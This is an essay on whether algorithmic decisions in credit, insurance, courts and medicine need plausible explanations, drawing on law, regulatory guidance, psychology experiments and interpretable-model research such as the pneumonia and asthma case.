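Someone refused a loan usually lacks the kind of training that a doctor can use to judge an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender must give the applicant the specific reasons for the refusal or tell him that he may ask for them. The official commentary on the regulation says these must be the lender's actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how a reason, such as the age of his car, relates to repaying a loan.

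The lender does not have to say how or why a reason counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that he had lived at his address too briefly. In effect, the explanation must be faithful but need not be plausible. A lender that replaced the age of the car with a false but more plausible reason would break the rule.

A faithful reason lets the applicant correct the car's age if the lender has it wrong. If the record is right, he knows what the lender held against him and can try another lender, which may not consider the car's age. But he can't dispute the connection between old cars and unpaid loans, because the lender has not told him what it thinks the connection is.

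European law entitles people to a somewhat fuller explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the General Data Protection Regulation promises to people subject to automated decisions.

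The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. She has to be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the same test as changing the browser in a job applicant's record.

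If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

The judgment concerns the link a model makes between a person's data and their score. Jade, the borrower whom a lender expects to default, could use this right to learn that the way she clicked on a website had lowered her score, but not to make the lender show that clicking is relevant to repayment. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would mainly add a requirement to show that relevance.

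### Evidence in court

American judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence are mainly concerned with reliability. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must persuade the judge that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Explaining why a method works can help to show that it is reliable, but a good test record can show that too.

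When a party offers a machine's output without an expert, no witness is there to answer questions about the method. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for public comment a draft Rule 707 that would hold such output to the same requirements as expert testimony, with an exception for the output of simple scientific instruments.

The last part of the test, reliable application to the facts of the case, requires more than good average performance. If a program identified a voice in a muffled recording, the judge would have to ask whether anyone had tested it on similar recordings, much as courts after *Florida v. Harris* ask about the circumstances of a drug dog's alert.

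### What became of intuition in banking

American bank regulators have asked for both testing and a degree of plausibility. In 2011 guidance on model risk (the harm a bank can suffer from a wrong or misused model), they told banks to compare each model's predictions with what happened. They added that experts could "check the intuition behind the outcomes". The bank's own reviewers would do this and government examiners could look at their work, but borrowers had no part in it.

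On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

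The new guidance has little force of its own. According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that examiners will object only if poor management of a model is linked to unsafe banking or to a breach of some other law. Examiners will therefore not object to a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even if nobody there can explain why its model works.

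The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as one that predicts who will default. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). The agencies plan to ask the public for information about how banks use AI models, including these two kinds. A bank that refuses a loan must still give the applicant its reasons, so it needs to know which inputs mattered even if it doesn't know why they predict default.

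### A rational explanation for insurance prices

Insurance regulators come closest to adopting the plausible-link requirement. In the United States, each state regulates its own insurers, and many insurers must file their pricing plans with the state. State law typically forbids prices that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, advises state officials on how to examine the models behind car and home insurance prices.

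Most of these are generalized linear models, a family of statistical models that combine many facts about a customer. In a common version, the model multiplies a base cost by a number for each fact:

expected cost = base cost × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …

Insurers call each of these numbers a relativity. If the base cost is $600, a customer with relativities of 1.25 for her neighbourhood and 0.9 for her driving record has an expected cost of $675. The NAIC suggests that officials obtain the formula and all its numbers so they can calculate the expected cost for any customer, real or hypothetical. This is a practical example of what Lipton calls simulatability, although an official might need a spreadsheet to do the calculation.

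Officials can also ask an insurer for a "rational explanation" of why an increase in each input should raise or lower its costs. The explanation must go beyond showing a correlation, but the NAIC says that proving causation is "neither practical nor expected", so a suspected mechanism is enough. The insurer explains each input once, to an official, before charging anyone. This takes much less work than explaining every decision, but nobody considers whether the explanation fits a particular customer.

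The NAIC gives the example of an insurer that uses murder or theft figures to predict wind damage. The connection is not obvious, so the insurer should support and explain it. The insurer might suggest that roofs are in worse repair where there is more crime. This explanation would be rational, but the insurer could offer it without inspecting any roofs, and it would leave open whether the crime figures were a proxy for race.

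The NAIC does not treat the explanation as the first thing to check. It sorts the information officials may want into four levels:

- **Level 1** is what they need to begin, including the model's inputs, its assumptions and how well its predictions match actual claims.
- **Level 2** is what they need to continue with all but the most basic models, including a general account of how the inputs relate to the risk of loss.
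- **Level 3** is for concerns that remain after that, and the explanation for each separate input belongs here.
- **Level 4** covers the finest details, which officials usually request only if they have serious concerns.

An official may therefore approve a model without asking for a separate explanation of each input. If she does ask and the insurer has no answer, the NAIC says only that "greater scrutiny may be appropriate". This is far milder than Grimmelmann and Westreich's proposal to presume discrimination, because the insurer can keep an input it cannot explain if the official is satisfied on other grounds.

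One reason for scrutiny is that an insurer, like the developer who searched 2,000 facts about employees, can find a convincing correlation by trying enough inputs. Even if a useless input passes the insurer's test only once in 1,000 times, the chance that at least one of 1,000 useless and unrelated inputs will pass is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The NAIC suggests that officials with serious concerns ask which inputs the insurer tried and rejected. This addresses the risk that an input was selected by chance more directly than a rational explanation does, because the insurer could probably think of a reason for any input it selected. But it is a level 4 request, so officials will normally ask for the explanation first.

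Officials may also check whether an input affects the price in the expected direction. Suppose drivers with a car alarm cost an insurer 30 percent less than other drivers, but the model gives them a relativity of 1.25, which raises their price by 25 percent. The NAIC regards such a reversal as a reason to ask whether these drivers are less risky in other ways. Perhaps they are mostly older, and among drivers of the same age, those with alarms cost more because people buy alarms where thieves are active.

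That explanation makes sense, but so would the opposite one, that alarms deter thieves and should lower the price. When an insurer files a plan, it already knows the direction of the effect in its data. Asking for the expected direction would be a harder test if insurers had to state it before they analysed their data.

In *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an industry group, objected to a draft of the NAIC's advice that asked insurers to document their "basic, causal understanding" of how each input related to risk. The group argued that this added a test of causation and intuitiveness "with no basis in controlling law", and that predicting losses from statistics was not a new way of classifying customers.

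The group had a point about the law. If a statute forbids only excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory prices, using an accurate input that nobody can explain does not obviously violate it. The NAIC states that its advice cannot change the legal standards for approving prices. It also leaves difficult questions for later guidance, including how much causation should matter and how to find inputs that stand in for a protected group.

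The NAIC does not decide whether an explanation is good enough either. Its staff now review models for states, but the NAIC (2025) says in its manual for these reviews that they do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any particular input. They also do not check separately for disparate impact. A state official has to make those judgments, and the NAIC acknowledges that many insurance departments have no actuary of their own.

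Actuaries who build pricing plans also have a professional standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 12* (2005), which does not require them to show cause and effect before using a characteristic to classify people. The board's proposed revision, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, would bring the standard closer to the NAIC's advice by requiring a rational explanation that the relationship between a characteristic and the risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". Actuaries would still not have to demonstrate a cause. The board took comments until May 2024, and its *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still listed the revision as a draft in June 2026.

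The draft differs from the NAIC's advice when evidence is scarce. The NAIC advises officials to check first how well a model fits past claims, and then to ask for explanations. Under the draft, an actuary who lacks clear evidence of a consistent relationship may use professional judgment to choose a characteristic for classifying customers. This may be unavoidable for a new kind of risk, such as damage by delivery drones, for which insurers have few past claims. But the draft would let an actuary use a characteristic that makes sense to her before anyone has shown that it predicts what customers will cost.

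## Whether people can tell a real link from a false one

The plausible-link requirement makes decisions more accurate only if people find real links plausible more often than false ones. An actuary who uses a characteristic because it makes sense to her, before anyone has tested it, assumes that what makes sense to her is usually true. An official who ignores a tested prediction until somebody offers a reason for it makes a similar assumption. A reason may still serve other purposes, such as giving a suspect or a job applicant something to dispute.

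### What a judge of plausibility adds

Suppose a developer tests 10,000 facts about past employees, and 100 of them have a real link with how long people stay in the job. Her statistical test has 80 percent power, so it detects 80 of the 100 real links. Its false-positive rate is 1 percent, so it also passes 99 of the 9,900 facts that have no link. Of the 179 predictors she finds, only 45 percent are real.

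She asks a colleague to go through them and keep those for which he can see a plausible link. A short formula gives the effect of his judgment:

odds after the check = odds before the check × (share of real links passed ÷ share of false links passed)

The odds, meaning the number of real links for every false one, start at 80 to 99, or about 0.8. The equation for updating them is the same kind that Lazic used to compare rival explanations in court, with the colleague's verdict as the new evidence. If the colleague passes 70 percent of the real links and 30 percent of the false ones, his approval multiplies the odds by about 2.3. If he is inventive enough to explain almost anything, and passes 95 percent of the real links and 90 percent of the false ones, his approval multiplies them by less than 1.06.

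| What happens after the first test | Real links left | False links left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| A discerning judge passes 70% of real links and 30% of false ones | 56 | 30 | 65% |
| An inventive judge passes 95% of real links and 90% of false ones | 76 | 89 | 46% |
| The developer repeats the test on fresh data | 64 | 1 | 98% |

The inventive judge has achieved almost nothing. He rejected 14 predictors and can give a reason for each of the 165 he kept, but more than half of those reasons explain a link that does not exist.

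He would do no better by being strict. If he passed only 10 percent of the real links and 10 percent of the false ones, he would keep 8 real links and 10 false ones, and the share of real links would still be 45 percent. A judge improves the list only if he passes a larger share of the real links than of the false ones.

The discerning judge improves the result, but he also rejects 24 real links. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A useless fact in a hiring model may only make its predictions a little worse, but a useless ground for suspicion may send the police to the wrong home.

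Retesting the predictors on different employees separates real links from false ones far better than either judge does. The test passes 80 percent of real links and 1 percent of false ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a link is real by 80. The developer would need more than five discerning judges, one after another, to match that. The judges would also have to make their mistakes independently, which seems unlikely for people who share much the same common sense.

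After the second test, the discerning judge would do more harm than good. He would discard about 19 of the 64 real links and remove, on average, less than one false link.

The calculation assumes that every false link is a coincidence. Fresh data are much worse at exposing shortcuts than coincidences. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the data at hand but not where people will use the model. If a hospital's old records make asthma seem to protect against death from pneumonia, a second batch from the same hospital will too.

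Suppose that 16 shortcuts have passed both tests, along with the 64 real links and the one coincidence. Only 79 percent of the predictors that passed are then real links. If the discerning judge accepts 70 percent of the real links and 30 percent of the rest, about 45 real links and 5 others remain, which raises the share of real links to 90 percent. Judging plausibility is therefore most useful when the new data have the same faults as the old.

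Selbst and Barocas report that model builders are interested in interpretable models partly because they distrust tests on held-out data, though they still regard testing as the main way to justify using a model.

The assumption that the judge would let through only 30 percent of the shortcuts is a guess. Some shortcuts look odd, such as relying on snow in a photograph to identify a wolf. Others make sense, such as relying on the number of tests a patient's doctors have ordered, which doesn't help with patients no doctor has examined yet.

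### Good reasons for false findings

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed how easily people can explain a false finding. Lazarsfeld (1949), in *The American Soldier*, was introducing readers to a huge study of soldiers in the Second World War, and gave them a list of its results. Grogan-Kaylor, in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, reproduces three of them for students:

- Better-educated men showed more psychoneurotic symptoms than men with less education.
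- Men from the country were usually in better spirits during their army life than men from the city.
- Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands.

Every statement on Lazarsfeld's list was the opposite of what the researchers had found, yet reasons for the statements come to mind quickly. An educated man may brood more on his situation, and a man from Georgia is used to hot summers. The sociologist Duncan Watts, interviewed about his book on common sense in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, said the statement about rural men makes perfect sense given the lives they were used to. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone should spend so much money and effort on establishing such obvious facts, and only then told his readers that the statements were reversed.

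The true results are no harder to explain. Educated men may have had more practice in handling unfamiliar situations, and city men were already used to crowds and queues. Lazarsfeld exaggerated slightly in calling all the statements opposites of the results, because the researchers found only that Southerners coped no better with the heat than Northerners, not that Northerners coped better. People can explain that too, since a hot summer at home is not much like a tropical island.

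A reader who can explain all of these results accepts every link, true or false, so his ability to explain a link doesn't change the odds that it is true. But Lazarsfeld was making a point about social research and did not run an experiment. He chose the statements himself, presumably because they sounded right, and did not count how many readers believed them. His list shows that some false findings are easy to explain, but not what share of false findings are, or whether true findings are easier to explain.

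Selbst and Barocas describe intuition as so powerful that people cannot resist speculating about hidden causes when something is unexplained. They also defend it. Social scientists have long asked whether a measure has face validity, meaning it appears to measure what it is supposed to, and they trust a model less if it relies on facts that seem irrelevant. Intuition also lets people think of competing explanations and argue about them. But it can lead people to reject a sound model because it is unfamiliar, or to accept a false discovery because it fits what they already believe.

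An insurer could use Lazarsfeld's trick to measure how far a particular official suffers from this. It could give her forty findings about its customers, half of them real and half with the direction reversed, and ask her to mark those where she sees a plausible link. The shares she marked in each half would be the two numbers the formula needs. If she marked eighteen of the real findings and seventeen of the reversed ones, nobody would have reason to value her approval of an insurer's "rational explanation".

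### Explanations that outlast their evidence

A bad explanation may do more harm than letting one false predictor through. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) asked whether people who have explained a relationship keep believing in it after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

In two experiments at Stanford University, students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each man had supposedly answered five questions from a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. The successful man was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the rest. The psychologists had made up the relationship between risk preference and success, and two men would have been very poor evidence for it anyway.

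Most of the 70 students in the first experiment wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a brave man rushing into a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. The others stressed the need to avoid foolhardy and impulsive action. The psychologists then told two-thirds of the students that the information was fictitious, that other students had seen the opposite, and that nobody running the experiment knew the true relationship. The students then said what they personally believed about firefighters in general.

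Their beliefs hardly changed. Students who had learned that the evidence was fictitious held slightly weaker views than those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. (A control group that had seen no evidence tended to think that risk-takers would make somewhat better firefighters.)

That experiment could not show whether writing the explanation caused the result, because everyone who read about the two men had been asked to write one. The second experiment had 60 students in six groups of ten, and only some of the students wrote an explanation. As one of the measures, students predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters would answer five new questions. The table gives the percentage of risky answers they expected from successful firefighters, minus the percentage they expected from unsuccessful ones.

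| | Read about a successful risk-taker | Read about a successful cautious man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the evidence was false | +42 | −39 | 81 |
| Learned it after writing an explanation | +37 | −31 | 68 |
| Learned it without writing an explanation | +26 | −10 | 36 |

If the students had returned to their original beliefs, the gap in the last two rows would have been close to zero. Learning the truth closed more than half of the gap among students who had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth among those who had.

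The groups were small, and writing an explanation had no significant effect on one of the three measures, though the effect was significant when the psychologists combined all three. They also considered whether the students had disbelieved the correction. In interviews afterwards, every student seemed able to describe it accurately, and none suspected that it was untrue. The students just thought that the relationship they had read about happened to be correct. One who had read about the successful risk-taker warned that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although students in the other group had become convinced that it was.

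Anderson and colleagues do not claim that holding on to a belief is always irrational. A false example may remind someone of a real cause she had overlooked, and she would then be right to keep some of her new belief. But the two groups' beliefs about firefighters had moved in opposite directions, so both groups could not have been learning the truth.

In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and two colleagues found that people who explained a possible outcome in someone's life came to think it more likely, even though nobody had told them it had happened. On this evidence, an official who has to think of a reason for a prediction may become more confident in it just because she has thought of one.

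Looking for a plausible link before testing a model may reveal a danger in time, but whoever finds the link may then be slower to give it up if the test goes badly. An insurer could reduce this risk by having one person write the explanation and another, who has not seen it, decide whether the test results are good enough.

### Predicting which findings will hold up

Lazarsfeld's readers and the Stanford students knew only what someone had chosen to tell them. People might do better with a fair mixture of true and false findings. Social scientists created something like such a mixture when they repeated well-known experiments and failed to reproduce several of the results.

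Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether replications of 27 prominent findings had succeeded. They were right 59 percent of the time, and 67 percent of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

This is better than guessing, so plausibility does carry some information. To see how much, suppose the developer's colleague is right 59 percent of the time about both real and false links. He passes 59 percent of the 80 real predictors and 41 percent of the 99 false ones, which leaves about 47 and 41. The share of real links rises from 45 to 54 percent, and he loses 33 real links on the way. (The two pass rates may well differ, since some people say yes more readily than others.)

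The 67 percent figure would be more useful, but the developer cannot put it directly into the formula. Her colleague would improve partly because he knew how strong the statistical evidence was, and her test has already used that evidence, so she would be counting it twice. The result is still encouraging for someone who has not yet looked at the evidence. Participants did better with both the finding and its evidence than with the finding alone, which fits the view that people should ask for a test as well as a link.

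The 59 percent figure may be too high or too low for the predictors a machine finds. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the conclusion that "counterintuitive findings are the least likely to be replicated successfully". The researchers blamed a scientific culture that strives for newsworthy results. If journals accept weaker evidence for surprising findings, then the surprising findings they publish will be false unusually often, and people can do well just by doubting whatever surprises them. A learning program doesn't select predictors for being surprising, so doubting the surprising ones would work less well on its results.

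The findings were also about human behaviour, which everyone knows something about. The same people would probably do worse at judging a link that involved a blood test. Doctors might do better, as those who saw the problem with asthma did, but the result for laypeople does not show how much a doctor's years of training would help.

### Judging one output at a time

A doctor at work usually has one patient, a program's diagnosis, and perhaps an explanation of it, rather than a list of relationships to sort into true and false. The same formula applies, with right and wrong diagnoses in place of real and false links.

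Several experiments had seemed to show that people decide better when a program explains its advice. In the recent studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the program did better alone than people did with its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the program's help, while the program alone was right 87 percent of the time. When a program is that much better than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often, even a bad explanation, will improve their results.

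Bansal and his co-authors made sure the program was about as good as the people. Their online study had 1,626 participants and three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one and 50 book reviews in the other. The program got 84 percent of these right. The third task was 20 logic questions from preparation material for the American law school admission test. The program got 65 percent of them right, and people in a pilot study got 67 percent.

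Some participants worked alone, others saw the program's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the program, according to a post hoc method. For the logic questions, it was a written argument of a sentence or two. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. They learned after each review whether they had been right, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy too high to reach by always following the program.

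People working with the program did better than people or the program alone, but the explanations added nothing measurable. On the beer reviews, participants alone were right 82 percent of the time. They were right 89 percent of the time when they saw the program's answer and its confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. The one-point difference could be due to chance, and the other two tasks gave the same result.

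The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the program's answer tended to make people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations encouraged people to agree with the program in both cases.

These effects can cancel out, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program is right about 84 of 100 reviews, and a reader accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. She will get about 84 right, because whenever she rejects a wrong answer she chooses the correct one. If explanations make her accept 92 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, she will still get about 84 right. But the ratio of the two acceptance rates in the formula falls from 1.8 to about 1.5, so her acceptance of an answer is weaker evidence that it is right.

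The book reviews were a partial exception. When the program was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5 percent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the program's mistakes on these reviews, and that they relied on it less after noticing a few obvious ones. If so, explanations mislead people less when they already know the answer and so least need the program.

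The program's stated confidence was a surprisingly good guide to whether its answers were right. In each set of 50 reviews, the program made eight mistakes, seven of them among its 25 least confident answers. A reader who trusted only the other 25 would have accepted 57 percent of the right answers and about 13 percent of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 4.6. For the people who judged psychology findings by their plausibility, the ratio was about 1.4. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and eight mistakes are not many, but a confidence score can evidently help people decide what to trust even though it explains nothing.

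One version of the study resembles the comparison Brennan-Marquez wants judges to make between the police's theory and its best rival. Participants saw the strongest evidence for both the program's answer and the other answer. This did not make them significantly more accurate than an explanation of the program's answer alone did. In another version, participants saw the rival evidence only when the program was unsure. They agreed with the program less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but still did not become significantly more accurate overall. These results are only weak evidence about warrants, because someone deciding whether a beer review is positive has far less to weigh than a judge does.

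For the logic questions, the researchers could find no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations, so one of them wrote the explanations by hand. This researcher shortened the preparation book's explanations for the correct answers and invented supporting arguments for the wrong ones, in the same style and of about the same length. They managed this for every wrong answer, although each question had only one right answer, which anyone could in principle find by reasoning. Inventing an argument would presumably be even easier for a wrong diagnosis or a wrong suspicion, where the truth may not be known for years.

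People also liked explanations that did not make them more accurate. On the logic questions, one group saw only the program's confidence, while another saw arguments for its answer and, when the program was unsure, for the rival answer too. The two groups were about equally accurate, but 63 percent of those who saw arguments rated the program's assistance as useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

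### Explanations in medicine

Doctors might use explanations better than people paid a few dollars to read beer reviews, because doctors know more about their subject and a mistake matters more to them. But much of the medical research measures whether doctors like or trust an explanation, and the results of the logic task show that this is a poor measure of whether it helps.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, about 16 percent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of these studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who said they understood and trusted coloured maps of the areas that had influenced a model. Another found that its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood and trusted one kind of explanation more than two others.

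A third study in that group measured how accurately 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a map of the parts of the scan that had influenced it. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without help, 87.7 percent with the prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and the map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Any improvement from practice would have favoured the map, because the surgeons saw it last.

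*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the program's advice was correct, so participants who agreed with it were right. The study therefore estimates how explanations affect the acceptance of correct advice but not of wrong advice, and using the formula requires both estimates. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that others test explanations with different kinds of error.

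In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians some wrong advice from a model and gave them a good chance to notice it. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe adequately, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. For some of the patients, they also saw a model's predictions. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see these predictions with an explanation and 231 to see them without one.

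When clinicians saw a sound model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points compared with using no model. Predictions from systematically biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this harm.

That is a worse result for the plausible-link requirement than anything in the beer reviews, because these explanations should have alerted clinicians to the models' bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations drew attention to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Any of these clinicians would have known that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but many followed the prediction despite the implausible link.

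One possible reason is that the explanations were images. A highlighted patch of an X-ray shows which area the model used but not what it inferred from that area, so the clinician has to work out that the model is treating old age as evidence of disease, and she may not do so while diagnosing the patient. A sentence such as "this model is more likely to report pneumonia in anyone over 80" might have worked better. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, called for better ways of communicating a model's reasons to clinicians.

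The clinicians were also free to use the predictions as they liked. A defender of the requirement could say that the study tested the effect of showing people explanations, whereas under the requirement they would have to disregard a prediction unless the link made sense. If each clinician had first had to write down why the highlighted area pointed to pneumonia, some would surely have noticed that they were looking at bones. Others might have found a reason, such as that frail old people often catch pneumonia, and writing it down might have made them harder to persuade that the model was wrong.

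## Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

When a model's inputs are named quantities, such as age and blood pressure, developers can often build a model that people can read. This is harder when the inputs are the thousands of pixels in an image, so developers often use a separate method to explain the model's output afterwards. A clinician who sees only a highlighted patch of an X-ray, for example, still has to guess what the model inferred from it.

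### One curve for each input

A generalized additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The x's are the inputs, and β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each f is a curve that shows how much its input adds or subtracts at each value. The function g converts the outcome to a scale on which the contributions can be added. For a risk of death, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds.

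If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear model. If the lines can bend, the risk can stay level until, say, age 50 and then climb, but the contribution of age still cannot depend on whether the patient has cancer. Lou, Caruana and colleagues note in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013) that such models are significantly less accurate than ones that let inputs interact, so they added terms for a few pairs of inputs. A person can read each term as a coloured grid.

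Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used this kind of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. A total score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 percent. If a patient who would otherwise have that score has a fever above 41.5°C, the fever adds about one point and raises her risk to 23 percent. If she is also 86 years old, her age adds another 0.35 and raises it to 30 percent. A doctor could calculate the same risk from the model's graphs with a calculator.

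### The asthma rule

The pneumonia case began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tried to predict patients' risk so that hospitals could admit those in danger and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived.)

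The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records only because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent them home instead.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have repaired the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected them because they did not know what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the number responsible and change it.

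Two decades later, the asthma pattern appeared again in the additive model. An expert could delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The developers had centred each curve so that its contributions averaged zero, which meant that deleting one would not bias the predictions as a whole.

The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, which nobody had recognized in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. An abstract for a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list. It also expresses the belief that the old neural network had learned these patterns too, which would justify the researchers' worry about what they could not see in it.

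Editing the asthma curve is hard because nobody can tell from the records how much asthma raises the risk for people who do not receive intensive care. Nearly all the patients with asthma received it. Deleting the curve treats asthma as irrelevant, which doctors believe is false, and redrawing it requires somebody to supply a number. The reason for the edit is what doctors know about how hospitals treat asthma, but the edited model would probably do worse in the usual test, on other patients from the same hospitals, because asthma was associated with survival there.

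### What the curves leave unexplained

A curve shows how the model uses an input, but not why the relationship holds. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their curves as causes, because adding or removing an input and retraining the model could change the other curves. Their curve for age jumps at 67, and they suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or their health insurance. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or because of an accident of the data. They did not test these explanations.

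Some strange curves revealed problems with the records. Risk was high at very low and very high heart rates, but the curve seemed uninformative between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because hospital staff had treated all such rates as normal and entered them as zero. Risk also seemed to fall after age 100, but very few patients were that old. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) proposes fixing this by forcing the curve never to fall with age.

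A readable model can also become too big to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built another one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93 percent, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor can check the main terms for her own patient but may never see a dangerous curve that affects someone else.

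### Whether readable models are less accurate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She calls it a myth that greater accuracy necessarily requires a model nobody can follow. She makes this claim most firmly for data with meaningful, named inputs, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

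One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. A three-rule model that used only age and the number of past crimes was equally accurate, and it leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If 1 percent of the entries on COMPAS forms are wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

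In another project, Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The researchers gained far more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. She argues that in such cases a readable model leads to better accuracy.

The hospital data support her, with some qualifications. Caruana and colleagues report these AUCs:

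| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many simple models combined) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| One curve per input | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves plus some pairs of inputs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model with pairs predicted deaths best and almost tied for best at predicting returns. But the table omits the neural network from the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia patients. That would put the network level with the readable model or slightly ahead. On the project's other set of patients, the network beat logistic regression by 0.09, so choosing logistic regression would have made predictions considerably less accurate.

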